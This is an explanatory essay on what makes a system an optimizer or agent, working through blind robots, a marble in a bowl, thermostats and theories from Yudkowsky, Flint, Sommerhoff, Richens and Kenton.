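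The robot has no information about its position, and Touchette and Lloyd's inequality doesn't require any. Stepping left into a wall is what they call a many-to-one action, like pressing an "off" button. The open-loop term is 3.5 bits, which accounts for the whole reduction in entropy. A robot can therefore succeed from many starting points without sensing anything. Someone who counted the bumps could still work out where the robot started, because it bumps the wall ten times if it starts at the left end and never if it starts at the right.

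The designer can make the robot reach the middle of the corridor by adding five steps to the right at the end of its list, so moving the target there doesn't reveal that the robot is following a fixed list. A perturbation can reveal this. If somebody carries the ten-step robot back to the right-hand end after eight steps, it has only two steps remaining and stops far short of the left-hand end. But a robot that never stops stepping left passes this test. It reaches the same one of the 11 cells from every start and returns there whenever somebody moves it, so it meets all three conditions of the robustness criterion without any signal about where it is.

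*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a companion to *Proof Explained*, compares two ways of keeping out noise. Earplugs block sound whatever the sound is, while noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound and produce an inverted wave to cancel it, so what they do depends on the sound. If we measured only how quiet it was inside the ear, we could mistake a good pair of earplugs for noise-cancelling headphones.

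The same thing can happen in the building with ten rooms. Suppose a shut door only stops a robot, and the dock holds the robot once it arrives. Some fixed list of moves will then bring a blind robot to the dock from every start in every layout with a path. To write the list, a programmer writes down a route for one start and one layout. They then work out where those moves would leave the robot in the next case, add a route from there, and repeat this for all 9,437,184 cases. Each case adds at most nine moves, so the list has fewer than 85 million. The searching robot needs at most 17 moves, but we could not tell the two robots apart by the width of their basins.

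To infer from a robot's success that it senses its position, we need to know what the surroundings would do on their own. The circular corridor has no wall to stop the robot, and any fixed move shifts all the starts round by the same amount, so the open-loop term is zero. A robot that reaches one cell from all 16 starts must therefore have four bits of information about its position. Control is harder still in a chaotic equation studied by Touchette and Lloyd, where small differences grow at every step and a controller has to keep gathering information just to stop the uncertainty from increasing.

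### Measuring optimization in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to score an outcome. His method ranks all possible outcomes by how well they meet the supposed goal, then divides the total number of outcomes by the number at least as good as the one the system reached. The base-2 logarithm of the result is the score in bits. If the outcomes are not equally likely by chance, their probabilities replace the counts.

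The building has ten rooms and the dock's room is the best, so a robot that gets there scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If the two rooms beside the dock are tied for second best, a robot that stops in either one scores log₂ (10/3), or 1.7 bits. A robot that ends up in the worst room scores zero. In a building with 1,024 rooms, reaching the dock would score ten bits.

The robot with the fixed list also scores 3.3 bits in the rare runs when all six doors are open, because the score depends on where a run ends, not on how many other layouts the robot could have handled. *Optimization*, a guide by Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, therefore lists robustness as a separate measure. It also lists retargetability, which is whether the system can be directed towards a different target, and power, which is optimization per unit of time.

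The score also depends on what counts as chance. If chance means picking a room at random, reaching the dock scores 3.3 bits. But a robot that wandered through open doors at random would eventually find the dock and, if the dock held it, still be there at the end. Against that baseline, given unlimited time, reaching the dock scores zero, and the searching robot could do better than chance only by getting there faster.

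The ranking has to be fixed before the run, or an observer could choose whatever happened as the target and give it the highest score. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* discusses this problem and reports that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. Its hardest case for anyone who considers the blind robot an optimizer is a cap on a bottle of water. Without the cap, the water could end up anywhere, but with it, the water stays in a tiny part of the room. Hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer, yet the corridor's walls limit where the blind robot ends up, much as the cap limits where the water ends up.

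### From success to an internal model

Even if success alone doesn't prove that a robot has sensors, a more demanding kind of success might prove that it has a model of its surroundings. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which people usually summarise with the paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady.

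Conant and Ashby's theorem is much weaker than its title. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its surroundings follows a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby then interpret the list of states and responses as a model. But the response may be the same in every state. The robot that always steps left regulates its position perfectly, and its "model" of the corridor is the instruction to step left.

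johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds a condition under which a regulator does need a model, namely that information has to pass through a bottleneck. Suppose a robot sees the whole floor plan, can keep only short notes, and learns afterwards which room to go to. If it might be any room, the most useful notes will amount to a map. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* warns, however, that the original theorem and this kind of repair concern how a regulator behaves and don't establish how it works inside.

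Control engineers have a stricter result, the *internal model principle*. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes it as requiring the controller to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. To cancel a steady hum perfectly, for example, a device needs its own oscillator at the same frequency. The principle concerns perfect regulation and holds only under specific assumptions about how the system and controller fit together.

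Richens and colleagues start from competence at many different goals. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. It can always see the current state, it can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance possible, where δ is its allowed rate of failure. They prove that anyone who can find out what the agent would do for each goal can then calculate P, the probability of any given transition, with an error of at most

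√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has a probability of 0.7, the agent is perfect and its goals have 101 steps, the error is at most about 0.065. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, this limit rises to about 0.092.

The method infers a probability from how an agent bets. Suppose a door has a faulty motor and opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot presses a button. The robot will press it 100 times, and must commit in advance to one of two goals: that the door opens more than r times, or that it opens r times or fewer. When r is small, a competent robot chooses the first goal. As r rises towards 70, it switches to the second. We can work out the probability from the value of r at which it switches, even if the robot doesn't store the probability anywhere.

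Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that only has to achieve its goal with its next action can be perfect while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. It has to know which button is most likely to open the door, but not how likely that is.

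The theorem also requires many goals, and the robot in the building has only one. If the doors never moved, a designer could paint an arrow in each of the nine other rooms, pointing to the next door on the way to the dock. A robot that followed the arrows would always arrive, but the arrows would show very little about the rest of the building. To send the robot from any room to any other, the designer would need 90 arrows. If they marked the shortest routes, someone who read all of them could work out which rooms opened into which. A table of responses can contain a map even if nobody drew one and the robot never uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues make the same reservation about their theorem, which shows that the information is in the agent's policy but doesn't show how the agent uses it.

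Their proof also requires the agent to see the complete state of its world, but the searching robot sees only the doors of the room it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of their world.

Some researchers hope for a more ambitious theorem showing that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains both a model of the world and a search process. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* says that nobody has yet proved it. Its commenters discuss a nuclear bomb as a possible counterexample. A bomb brings almost any city to the same state, but only because hardly anything can withstand it. One commenter suggests that the theorem might have to require actions that are specific to the starting situation. The searching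 robot would meet that requirement because it takes different doors in different layouts, but the robot that always steps left would not.

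## A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl

Like the robot that always steps left, a marble in a bowl has no sensors, but it also lacks the robot's motor and program. It rolls to the lowest point from anywhere inside the rim, even if somebody knocks it on the way. Few people would say the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom, so it is the standard counterexample to the robustness criterion.

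### Why the marble ends up at the bottom

Let x be the marble's distance from the lowest point, positive on one side and negative on the other. For small swings, the marble's equation of motion is

m d²x/dt² = −kx − c dx/dt

Here m is the marble's mass, k is the strength of the pull back towards the bottom for each unit of distance, and c is the strength of the friction. If the friction is light, the solution is

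x(t) = a e^(−ct/2m) cos(ωt + θ)

The marble rolls back and forth at a rate set by ω, and its swings get smaller. Its starting position and speed determine a and θ, but the shrinking exponential multiplies the whole expression, so their effect fades to nothing. In the equation for the wound clock's phase, by contrast, the starting value is a separate term that doesn't shrink.

An argument from energy covers larger swings and bowls of other shapes with a single low point. The marble loses energy to friction whenever it moves. If it stops for an instant anywhere but the bottom, the slope sets it moving again, so it keeps losing energy until it rests at the bottom. Without friction, it would roll back and forth forever.

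Suppose the bowl is 30 centimetres across and 5 centimetres deep, and the marble counts as having arrived once it stays within a millimetre of the lowest point. Seen from above, this target set covers 1/22,500 of the bowl's area. The basin of attraction includes every position in the bowl, at any speed too low to carry the marble over the rim. If friction halves the swing every two seconds, a marble released at the rim settles in about 15 seconds. If someone then pushes it 10 centimetres up the side and lets go, it settles again in about 13 seconds. The marble therefore meets all three conditions of the criterion.

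The marble even does well on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization. It scores log₂ 22,500, or about 14.5 bits, for reaching the target, compared with a random position in the bowl. The robot that found its dock among ten rooms scored 3.3 bits. A bowl twice as wide would add two bits to the marble's score.

### Plasticity and directive correlation

Mid-twentieth-century philosophers who tried to define goal-directed behaviour wanted a definition that covered animals and guided missiles but not marbles. Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), proposed *plasticity* as the mark of such behaviour. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same goal in different circumstances, often through different chains of causes. He used the term *variancy* for the full set of circumstances in which the system would reach the goal.

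The marble's variancy is enormous. Braithwaite thought that explaining behavior by a goal is useful when we have learned a system's variancy from its past successes, and much less useful when we can deduce it from causal laws. We can predict where the marble will go from mechanics, so a goal adds nothing. But then whether a system has a goal depends on what the observer knows. Someone who had watched a thousand marbles but never studied mechanics would have good reason to explain their motion by a goal. An engineer who understood every line of a robot's program would have no reason to explain its behavior that way.

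In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff looked for a relation between events that would hold regardless of what the observer knew. His *directive correlation* has four terms. G is the goal, which he called the focal condition. E is the state of the surroundings shortly before G, and R is the system's response at that same moment. The *coenetic variable*, CV, is an earlier circumstance that influences both E and R. R is directively correlated with E if two conditions hold. A different CV, within some range, would have changed both R and E, and the R and E produced by the same value of CV lead to G, while an R from one value combined with an E from another does not.

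Sommerhoff's example is a gun firing at an aircraft. Suppose the aircraft flies at a steady speed across the line of fire, and the shell takes five seconds to reach its path. The gunner has to aim at the point where the aircraft will be:

| Aircraft's speed when sighted (CV) | Distance it will cover before the shell arrives (E) | Distance ahead the gunner aims (R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 metres a second | 400 metres | 400 metres | Hit |
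| 100 metres a second | 500 metres | 500 metres | Hit |
| 120 metres a second | 600 metres | 600 metres | Hit |

A gun that always aimed 500 metres ahead would also hit the aircraft flying at 100 metres a second, so one hit doesn't show that the aim depends on the speed. Sommerhoff's definition depends on what would have happened at other speeds. It doesn't require feedback after firing, so it includes the snake that cannot adjust its strike midway.

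In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel described a similar arrangement inside a system. The states of the system's parts together determine whether it is in some condition G. If one part changes in a way that would by itself end G, the others change in ways that preserve or restore it. Nagel called a system that does this for a range of changes *directively organized* with respect to G. His example is body temperature. When heat loss would otherwise lower it, the blood vessels near the skin narrow and less heat escapes.

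The marble seems to fit both accounts. In Sommerhoff's terms, CV is the marble's release point, E is its distance from the bottom a moment later and R is the pull of the slope. The slope pulls a marble on the right to the left, and one on the left to the right. Both combinations of E and R lead to the bottom, but a marble on the right that was pulled to the right would go over the rim.

### Could the response have been different?

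Sommerhoff and Nagel each added an *orthogonality condition* to exclude such cases. Their definitions differed, but both required that the system's response be able to vary independently of the circumstance it compensates for. Sommerhoff's later example is a hen pecking at grain. When the grain is on her left, she pecks to the left. A mechanical hen might peck straight ahead wherever the grain was, and a badly built one might peck at the mirror-image spot on the right. The grain's position alone does not determine where a hen pecks, so something about the real hen must explain why she pecks in the right place.

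The marble fails this test. If it is 5 centimetres to the right of the bottom, the slope pulls it left with a force of 5k. Nobody can change that force while leaving the marble, the bowl and gravity as they are. A pendulum returning to rest fails for the same reason.

A second device would pass the test. A marble sits on a flat tray, with a camera above it and motors underneath. The further the marble is from the centre, the more steeply the motors tilt the tray to roll it back. With the right settings and no delay, the marble follows the same equation as the one in the bowl, so films of the two marbles' positions would look the same. But if somebody covered the camera or swapped two wires, the tray would tilt differently with the marble in the same place.

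A critic can answer that somebody could also turn the bowl upside down, and the marble would roll outwards. And once an engineer has soldered the tray's wires, physics determines its tilt as strictly as it determines the pull of the bowl. Whether a response "could have been different" therefore depends on what we hold constant. The best defence of the condition is that we can alter the signal from the camera to the motors without touching the marble or the surface under it. The bowl has no such signal to alter, because its slope acts on the marble directly.

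Even with this defence, the condition excludes a plain pendulum but lets through other trivial cases, such as George Graham's mercury pendulum. Temperature is the coenetic variable, the length of the rod is E, the height of the compensating mercury is R, and a steady rate is G. The response is independent of the circumstance because someone could cool the jar with ice while the rod stayed warm. The pendulum therefore meets the condition, although hardly anyone would say that a jar of mercury has the goal of keeping a clock steady. Graham had that goal when he chose how much mercury to use.

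### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) accepts the marble as a case of optimization. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps heading for the same targets despite perturbations. This is almost the robustness criterion, but Flint applies it to a whole physical system, including both what changes and what causes the change. He asks whether the marble and the bowl together form an optimizing system, and doesn't look for an optimizer inside it.

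His first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly moves x a small step down the slope of the curve (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. A first guess of 1 becomes 1.004 and gradually rises to 1.414. The guess moves downhill without overshooting, like a marble in thick oil. If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next step brings the guess down to 2.916, and it still ends up at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

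Some numbers lie outside the basin of Flint's program, although he writes that the first guess can be any number. If the program starts from −1, it ends at the curve's other low point, −1.414. If it starts from 23, it jumps to −25.5 and then to 40.5, and the jumps keep growing, like the swings of the machine that corrected its course too strongly.

Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects:

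- *Robustness* is the number of ways in which one can perturb the system, and how far, before it stops heading for its targets. A self-driving car can recover if somebody moves it to another street, but perhaps not if somebody alters its computer's memory.
- *Duality* is the extent to which the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that undergoes it. A robot moving a vase divides easily. A tree that grows back after somebody cuts it down does not, because no part of it does the growing on behalf of the rest.
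- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system different targets while leaving it just as good at reaching them. Altering a few memory cells may send the robot's vase to another shelf. To give a tree leaves of another shape, one would have to alter the genes in all its cells.

Some systems don't meet the definition. If somebody moves one of several rolling billiard balls, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays in it, much as a clock set slow stays slow. A bottle with a cap doesn't meet the definition either, because the water starts in the bottle and the cap would not bring back a molecule that got out. One reader replied that a cap that let molecules in but not out would gradually collect all the water in a sealed room. That would make the bottle an optimizing system, but such a cap would be a version of Maxwell's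 demon and would need a memory or a supply of energy.

### Adding a robot to the bowl

Flint calls the marble a weak case of optimization, and compares it with the same marble attended by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. (He uses a ball in a valley.) His reasoning gives the following results:

| What somebody does | Marble in a bowl | Marble in a bowl with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moves or knocks the marble inside the bowl | It reaches the bottom | It reaches the bottom |
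| Puts a barrier across the slope | It stops at the barrier | The robot lifts it over |
| Replaces the marble with a cube | The cube stays where it is | The robot carries the cube down |
| Lifts the marble out of the bowl | It stays outside | The robot puts it back, if it can reach |
| Cuts a wire in the robot | No robot to damage | The marble rolls down unless a barrier stops it |
| Reverses one sign in the robot's program | No program to alter | The robot takes the marble to the highest point |

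The barrier distinguishes the two systems because the marble comes to rest against it, as James's iron filings rested against the card. The changes in the first row do not distinguish them, although these are the changes people usually have in mind when they call the marble robust.

Flint concludes that systems lie on a continuous gradient of robustness, with no sharp boundary between those that optimize and those that do not. The last two rows show why it is hard to place a system on that gradient. He points out that the robot adds new ways to fail, many of them microscopic, whereas almost no microscopic change would keep a marble from reaching the bottom of a bowl. Cutting the wire leaves the marble to gravity, but reversing the sign makes the system work against gravity and do worse than the marble would alone. The system with the robot is more robust if we count barriers and cubes, but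 less robust if we count every memory cell in which a changed bit would cause a failure. Flint gives no rule for weighing one kind of perturbation against another.

The systems differ more clearly in retargetability, the ability to change a system's target without weakening its pursuit. If the bowl is part of a sphere, one has to tilt it by about ten degrees to move its lowest point 4 centimetres along the surface. In the robot, changing a single stored number may be enough to change the target. Flint suggests that retargetability may point towards something like the idea of an agent.

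### Black holes, heat and going ever faster

If the marble counts as an optimizing system, so do many other things. One reader asked Flint whether a galaxy would be optimizing for a bigger black hole if a large one were added to its middle and drew in matter from all around. Flint replied that the galaxy was an optimizing system, much like a ball rolling downhill, and that his definition was therefore not yet a good definition of agency.

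A review published with the essay argues that the missing ingredient is learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it will be in. A marble reaches the bottom of a bowl, but it cannot get around a barrier. The reviewer adds that a theory of optimization without learning would put spreading bacteria and runaway global warming in the same class as artificial agents, although they call for very different remedies. Requiring learning would exclude the marble, but also a robot whose designer had programmed it for one bowl with one barrier.

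On Flint's account, the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, even though it seems to tend towards maximum entropy from any starting configuration. At maximum entropy, matter and energy are spread almost evenly. Flint argues that nearly all possible configurations of the universe are already close to that state, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin.

Other readers pointed out that a closed system's entropy does not fall, so in one sense no closed system moves into a smaller set of configurations. A mushroom growing in a sealed box uses up food and gives off heat, and the atoms in the box can be arranged in more ways at the end than at the beginning. Likewise, a 5-gram marble that rolls down from the rim turns about 0.0025 joules of energy into heat. At room temperature, that adds nearly 10^18 bits of entropy to the bowl and the air, while the uncertainty about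 the marble's position falls by 14.5 bits.

The marble's target set is therefore small only in a description that includes its position and leaves out the movements of the molecules around it. This is awkward for Flint, who insists on analysing complete physical systems. To address the related worry that every system eventually runs down, he proposes assuming an outside source of power or limiting the time considered, but neither refinement is a way to choose which features of the system to describe. We normally pick the marble's position because we are interested in marbles, so Samengo's point that the observer has already made a choice applies here too.

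Some goals have no final state. A person who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever their speed, so there is no target set for them to reach. Flint himself treats someone working to make money as part of an optimizing system, and notes that a bank balance has no upper limit.

Several readers proposed replacing the target set with a ranking of configurations and looking for a robust tendency to move up it. Flint objected that one can always invent a ranking to match whatever the system does, which is also a danger with Yudkowsky's score. A reader answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If somebody moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so the only ranking that fits is one in which all configurations are equal. Another reader noted that target sets have the same weakness, because one can call any place where a system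 ends up its target. The definition therefore needs either a small target set or a simple ranking. Flint came to think that a version with rankings was possible if it measured how tightly the ranking constrained the system.

*Order-theoretic optimization* later took that approach. It orders the states of a system and notes that the order need not be anyone's preference, because an optimizing system may contain no optimizer.

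The marble shows why the choice of ranking matters. If we rank lower positions as better, the marble spends half its time moving the wrong way, because each swing carries it up the far side of the bowl. It never moves the wrong way if we instead rank configurations with less mechanical energy as better. But we can't tell from the marble itself that it is reducing energy "on purpose", and the energy ranking is attractive mainly because it makes the marble look consistent.

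### Guidance from outside

Flint's definition doesn't single out any part of the system as guiding it. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea say the guidance comes from the surroundings. Under their *field theory*, a thing is goal-directed when it is directed by something larger that surrounds it, which they call a field. For example, sunlight directs a sunflower as it turns through the day. Their two marks of goal-directedness, taken from Nagel, are *persistence* (returning to a path after being knocked off it) and *plasticity* (finding the path from different starting points). They count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, with gravity as its field, so the marble would qualify too.

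Babcock and McShea's best case is the dung beetle. After making a ball of dung, a beetle has to get it away from the pile before other beetles steal it. The beetle keeps to its course through grass, over stones, and even across an experimenter's hand. Babcock and McShea argue that a fixed series of leg movements could not produce this, because one knock would permanently send the beetle off course, as happens to the robot programmed to take ten steps. The beetle steers by the pattern of polarized light in the sky, which is still there after every stumble. When researchers used small shields to block beetles' view of the sky, the beetles could not find their way from the pile.

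The experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but it is weaker evidence that the beetle's direction comes from the light. A radio-controlled clock also goes wrong in a steel cabinet, and covering the camera would make the tray useless. Polarized light gives the beetle a bearing, as a compass would, without showing where the pile is. Two beetles can leave the same pile in opposite directions under the same sky, so the difference between their courses must come from the beetles. A pebble beside the pile is under the same light and doesn't move. Babcock and McShea describe nerve cells whose activity corresponds to "celestial snapshots", and they accept that knowing the field is not enough to predict whether something in it will be goal-directed.

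They think the marble and the beetle differ in agency, which they define as control of a thing by fields inside it and distinguish from goal-directedness. A swimmer dragged out to sea by a current and a swimmer who heads out to escape noisy children both move away from the shore in a goal-directed way. Only the second moves as an agent, because the wish for quiet that directs her muscles is part of her. A rock controls no part of itself. A bacterium controls the whip-like tail that drives it, so it has a little agency, and a beetle has more because it contains more layers of control.

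This allows Babcock and McShea to call the marble goal-directed without treating it as a simple animal. But they must also say that a beetle with its eyes covered has more agency than one that can see, since no outside field is steering it. They must likewise say that a hurricane has some agency, because its rotation shapes its eye. They accept both results and regard the first as a merit of the theory, because an organism does best by giving up some control to its surroundings. Anyone who uses "agent" for things that pursue goals well has a strong reason to reject a definition that gives a beetle more agency when it is lost.

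### Degree or kind

If robustness is the measure, the marble and the robot differ only in degree, and it is easy to think of cases between them. A marble released high enough will roll over a low ridge, but it cannot cross one higher than its starting point, because it only loses energy. If somebody keeps shaking the bowl, the marble may eventually hop over a higher ridge, and a robot with short arms could lift it over one higher still. No obvious goal appears at any point in this series.

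Anyone who thinks a marble and an agent differ in kind has to base the distinction on something other than the range of obstacles each can overcome. One of Flint's readers suggested looking at computation instead of outcomes, and counting a system as an optimizer if it plans towards a goal. The same reader pointed out that flicking a switch can turn off a powerful machine, so we can't say which perturbations are large until we know which part of the system does the optimizing. Dovetail uses "optimization" for both the rolling ball and the agent, but reserves "trying" for the agent. That matches ordinary speech, but it leaves open what trying consists of.

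The marble on the tray is a better comparison than the robot because it separates robustness from having a goal. The tray is no more robust than the bowl. It brings the marble back from the same distances at the same speed, and it fails in a power cut or when dust covers the camera, which wouldn't affect the bowl. By robustness alone, the bowl would have the stronger claim to a goal, but the tray is the more plausible candidate because its motors act on a signal about where the marble is. Somebody can change that signal, or the point to which the motors return the marble, without moving the marble. Making the bowl wider or its sides steeper would not give it a signal or a return point that could be changed in this way.

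## A thermostat

Unlike the bowl, the tilting tray had a signal about where the marble was and a return point that somebody could change. A household thermostat has the equivalent of both, and it is often used as an example in arguments about how little a machine needs to have a goal.

### Round the loop

The sensor in a common type of thermostat is a coil made of two metals, which bends as its temperature changes. As the room cools, the coil bends until it touches a contact screw, closing a circuit that turns on the heater. As the heater warms the room, the coil bends away and the circuit breaks. *Systems Theory in Design* (Dubberly Design Office, 2020) illustrates this sequence. Moving the coil with a lever changes the *set point*, which is the temperature at which the coil touches the screw.

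*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a book chapter on feedback in machines and people, describes such a loop as a sensor, a comparator and an effector. The comparator finds the difference between the sensed value and the set point, and the effector acts on that difference. If a car's cruise control has a set point of 65 miles an hour and the car is doing 70, the comparator subtracts one speed from the other to get an error of 5 miles an hour, and the throttle closes a little. In the thermostat, the gap between coil and screw acts as the comparator, and the heater is the effector.

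The room's temperature, T, follows the equation

dT/dt = −a(T − T_out) + hu

T_out is the temperature outdoors, a is the rate at which the room loses heat for each degree of difference, and h is the rate at which the heater would warm the room if no heat escaped. The thermostat controls only u, which is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the heater can keep the room 40 °C warmer than the air outdoors if it never stops. A thermostat set to 20 °C then compares as follows with a timer that runs the heater for five minutes in every ten:

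| Outdoors | Room with the timer | Room with the thermostat | Share of the time the thermostat runs the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C | A quarter |
| 0 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | Half |
| −10 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | Three quarters |
| −30 °C | −10 °C | 10 °C | All of it |

While the outdoor temperature stays at 0 °C, the room with the timer meets the robustness criterion. It behaves like the marble in the bowl, settling at about 20 °C whatever its starting temperature and returning there after somebody opens a window for a few minutes. Only a change in the weather shows that the thermostat, unlike the timer, adjusts how long the heater runs.

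The thermostat does this without any information about the weather. According to the chapter, cruise control likewise senses only the car's speed, not a hill, a headwind or a trailer. A driver who uses it can predict when they will arrive but not how much fuel they will burn, because the system varies the fuel to hold the speed steady. The chapter, which presents the theories of the engineer William Powers, concludes that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. If somebody puts a lamp under the thermostat, the coil stays warm while the rest of the room goes cold. It is then unclear whether to say its goal is a warm room or a warm coil, as with the radio clock that follows a wrong signal.

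### Which systems contain feedback?

Mayr (1970), in *The Origins of Feedback Control*, traces feedback to three separate lines of invention: the water clock, the thermostat and devices for controlling windmills. People built these feedback loops deliberately, but it is harder to say which other physical systems contain one. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that Rosenblueth, his colleagues and their critics had argued about purpose while largely accepting the concept of feedback on "more or less intuitive grounds".

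Intuition soon runs into trouble. With the heater off, the room's equation is just

dT/dt = −a(T − T_out)

We could call T_out the set point, T − T_out the error, and the heat flowing through the walls the correction. We could read the marble's equation the same way, with the bottom of the bowl as the set point and the pull of the slope as the correction. If that is enough for feedback, everything that settles has feedback, and we can't use it to distinguish the tray from the bowl. The chapter on purpose repeats Powers's story of a cyberneticist who said that purposeful behaviour could be explained the way Newton's theory of gravity explains a drop of water sliding down a slope. The chapter objects that this ignores the closed loop, but the objection works only if the drop has no closed loop.

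A stricter test is whether the error signal is separable from the thing it corrects. Cutting the thermostat's wire stops the heater from responding to the temperature, but the room loses heat as before. Stopping an unheated room from responding to the cold outdoors would require insulating the walls, which changes the room itself. The thermostat's set point is also separable, because someone can move it from 20 to 23 °C without affecting the walls, the heater or the weather, whereas an unheated room settles at a different temperature only if the weather changes.

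The float valve passes this test, because a plumber can unhook the rod that links the float to the valve. But separation comes in degrees. Cruise control has an electrical signal whose size depends on the size of the error. The simple thermostat has no such signal, because its coil either touches the screw or doesn't. One strip of metal also serves as sensor, comparator and half of the switch. Any sharp line between thermostats and marbles will therefore leave some devices hard to classify.

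According to the chapter, a more fundamental difference between a machine and a driver is where the set point comes from. Somebody else sets the thermostat, but nobody can turn a knob on a driver. A passenger may ask the driver to slow down, and the driver may speed up to annoy them. But this seems to be a difference in who chooses the goal, not in whether there is one. A courier, for example, has the goal of reaching an address that somebody else chose.

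### Reversing the heater

The disturbances so far have changed the temperature or the weather, but a disturbance can also change what the thermostat's own action does. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, so that closing the circuit cools the room. The set point is 20 °C and the room is at 19 °C, so the thermostat closes the circuit. The room gets colder, so the circuit stays closed. It is 15 °C outdoors and the conditioner can keep the room at most 10 °C cooler than that, so the room cools to 5 °C.

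If the room starts at 25 °C, the thermostat leaves the conditioner off at first, but the room drifts down towards 15 °C, and the conditioner starts when the temperature passes 20 °C. The room therefore ends up at 5 °C whatever temperature it starts at, and it returns there if somebody briefly warms it. Under the robustness criterion, the system now has the goal of keeping the room at 5 °C, although the lever still points to 20 °C.

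The installer would soon change the setting. Turning the lever down to 0 °C stops the conditioner, so the room warms back up to 15 °C. The same evidence is available at the thermostat, because its coil cools whenever the circuit closes, but no part of the thermostat can use that evidence to change how it responds.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts a firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it blocks the flow only by accident.

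Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it heads left, the chance is 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will head left. It will also head left if the experimenter leaves the ice alone but puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. If the experimenter makes both changes, the mouse should head right again.

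Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They distinguish the events of a single trial, such as where the mouse ends up, from the *mechanisms* behind them, such as how slippery the ice is and what rule the mouse follows. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, runs enough trials for the mouse to learn, and checks whether its rule has changed. In a further experiment, the chance of cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

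By this definition, the thermostat is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a heater that somebody has changed so that it cools the room, and note that an existing thermostat would not adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program's responses are usually fixed after training, but training it in a changed world would have produced different ones.

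The problem is that almost any artefact counts as part of an agent if we include the process that created it. George Graham would have used a different amount of mercury if his pendulum rod had been brass, so the pendulum and Graham together are an agent. So are the rock and a plumber, if the plumber chose it to fit the pipe. These conclusions are reasonable as long as we remember that only Graham and the plumber do the adapting.

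An engineer could also make a thermostat that adapts by itself, by adding a rule that swaps "on" and "off" if the temperature has fallen for an hour with the circuit closed. This thermostat would recover from the electrician's mistake, but not from a change that made the heater work only when the circuit opened and closed ten times a minute. An engineer who investigated might work that out. Adapting to changed consequences is therefore a matter of degree, like robustness, whereas Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes or a no.

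### Goals that earn their keep by predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by considering how well an observer can predict a system's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes two of his strategies. In the *physical stance*, the observer predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given certain beliefs and desires. An observer properly attributes a goal to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well and economically, even if the observer hasn't found the goal written down inside it.

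The intentional stance doesn't help explain a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A program that plays the board game Go is at the other extreme. Its network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but anyone can grasp "it wants to win". Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues consider it a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

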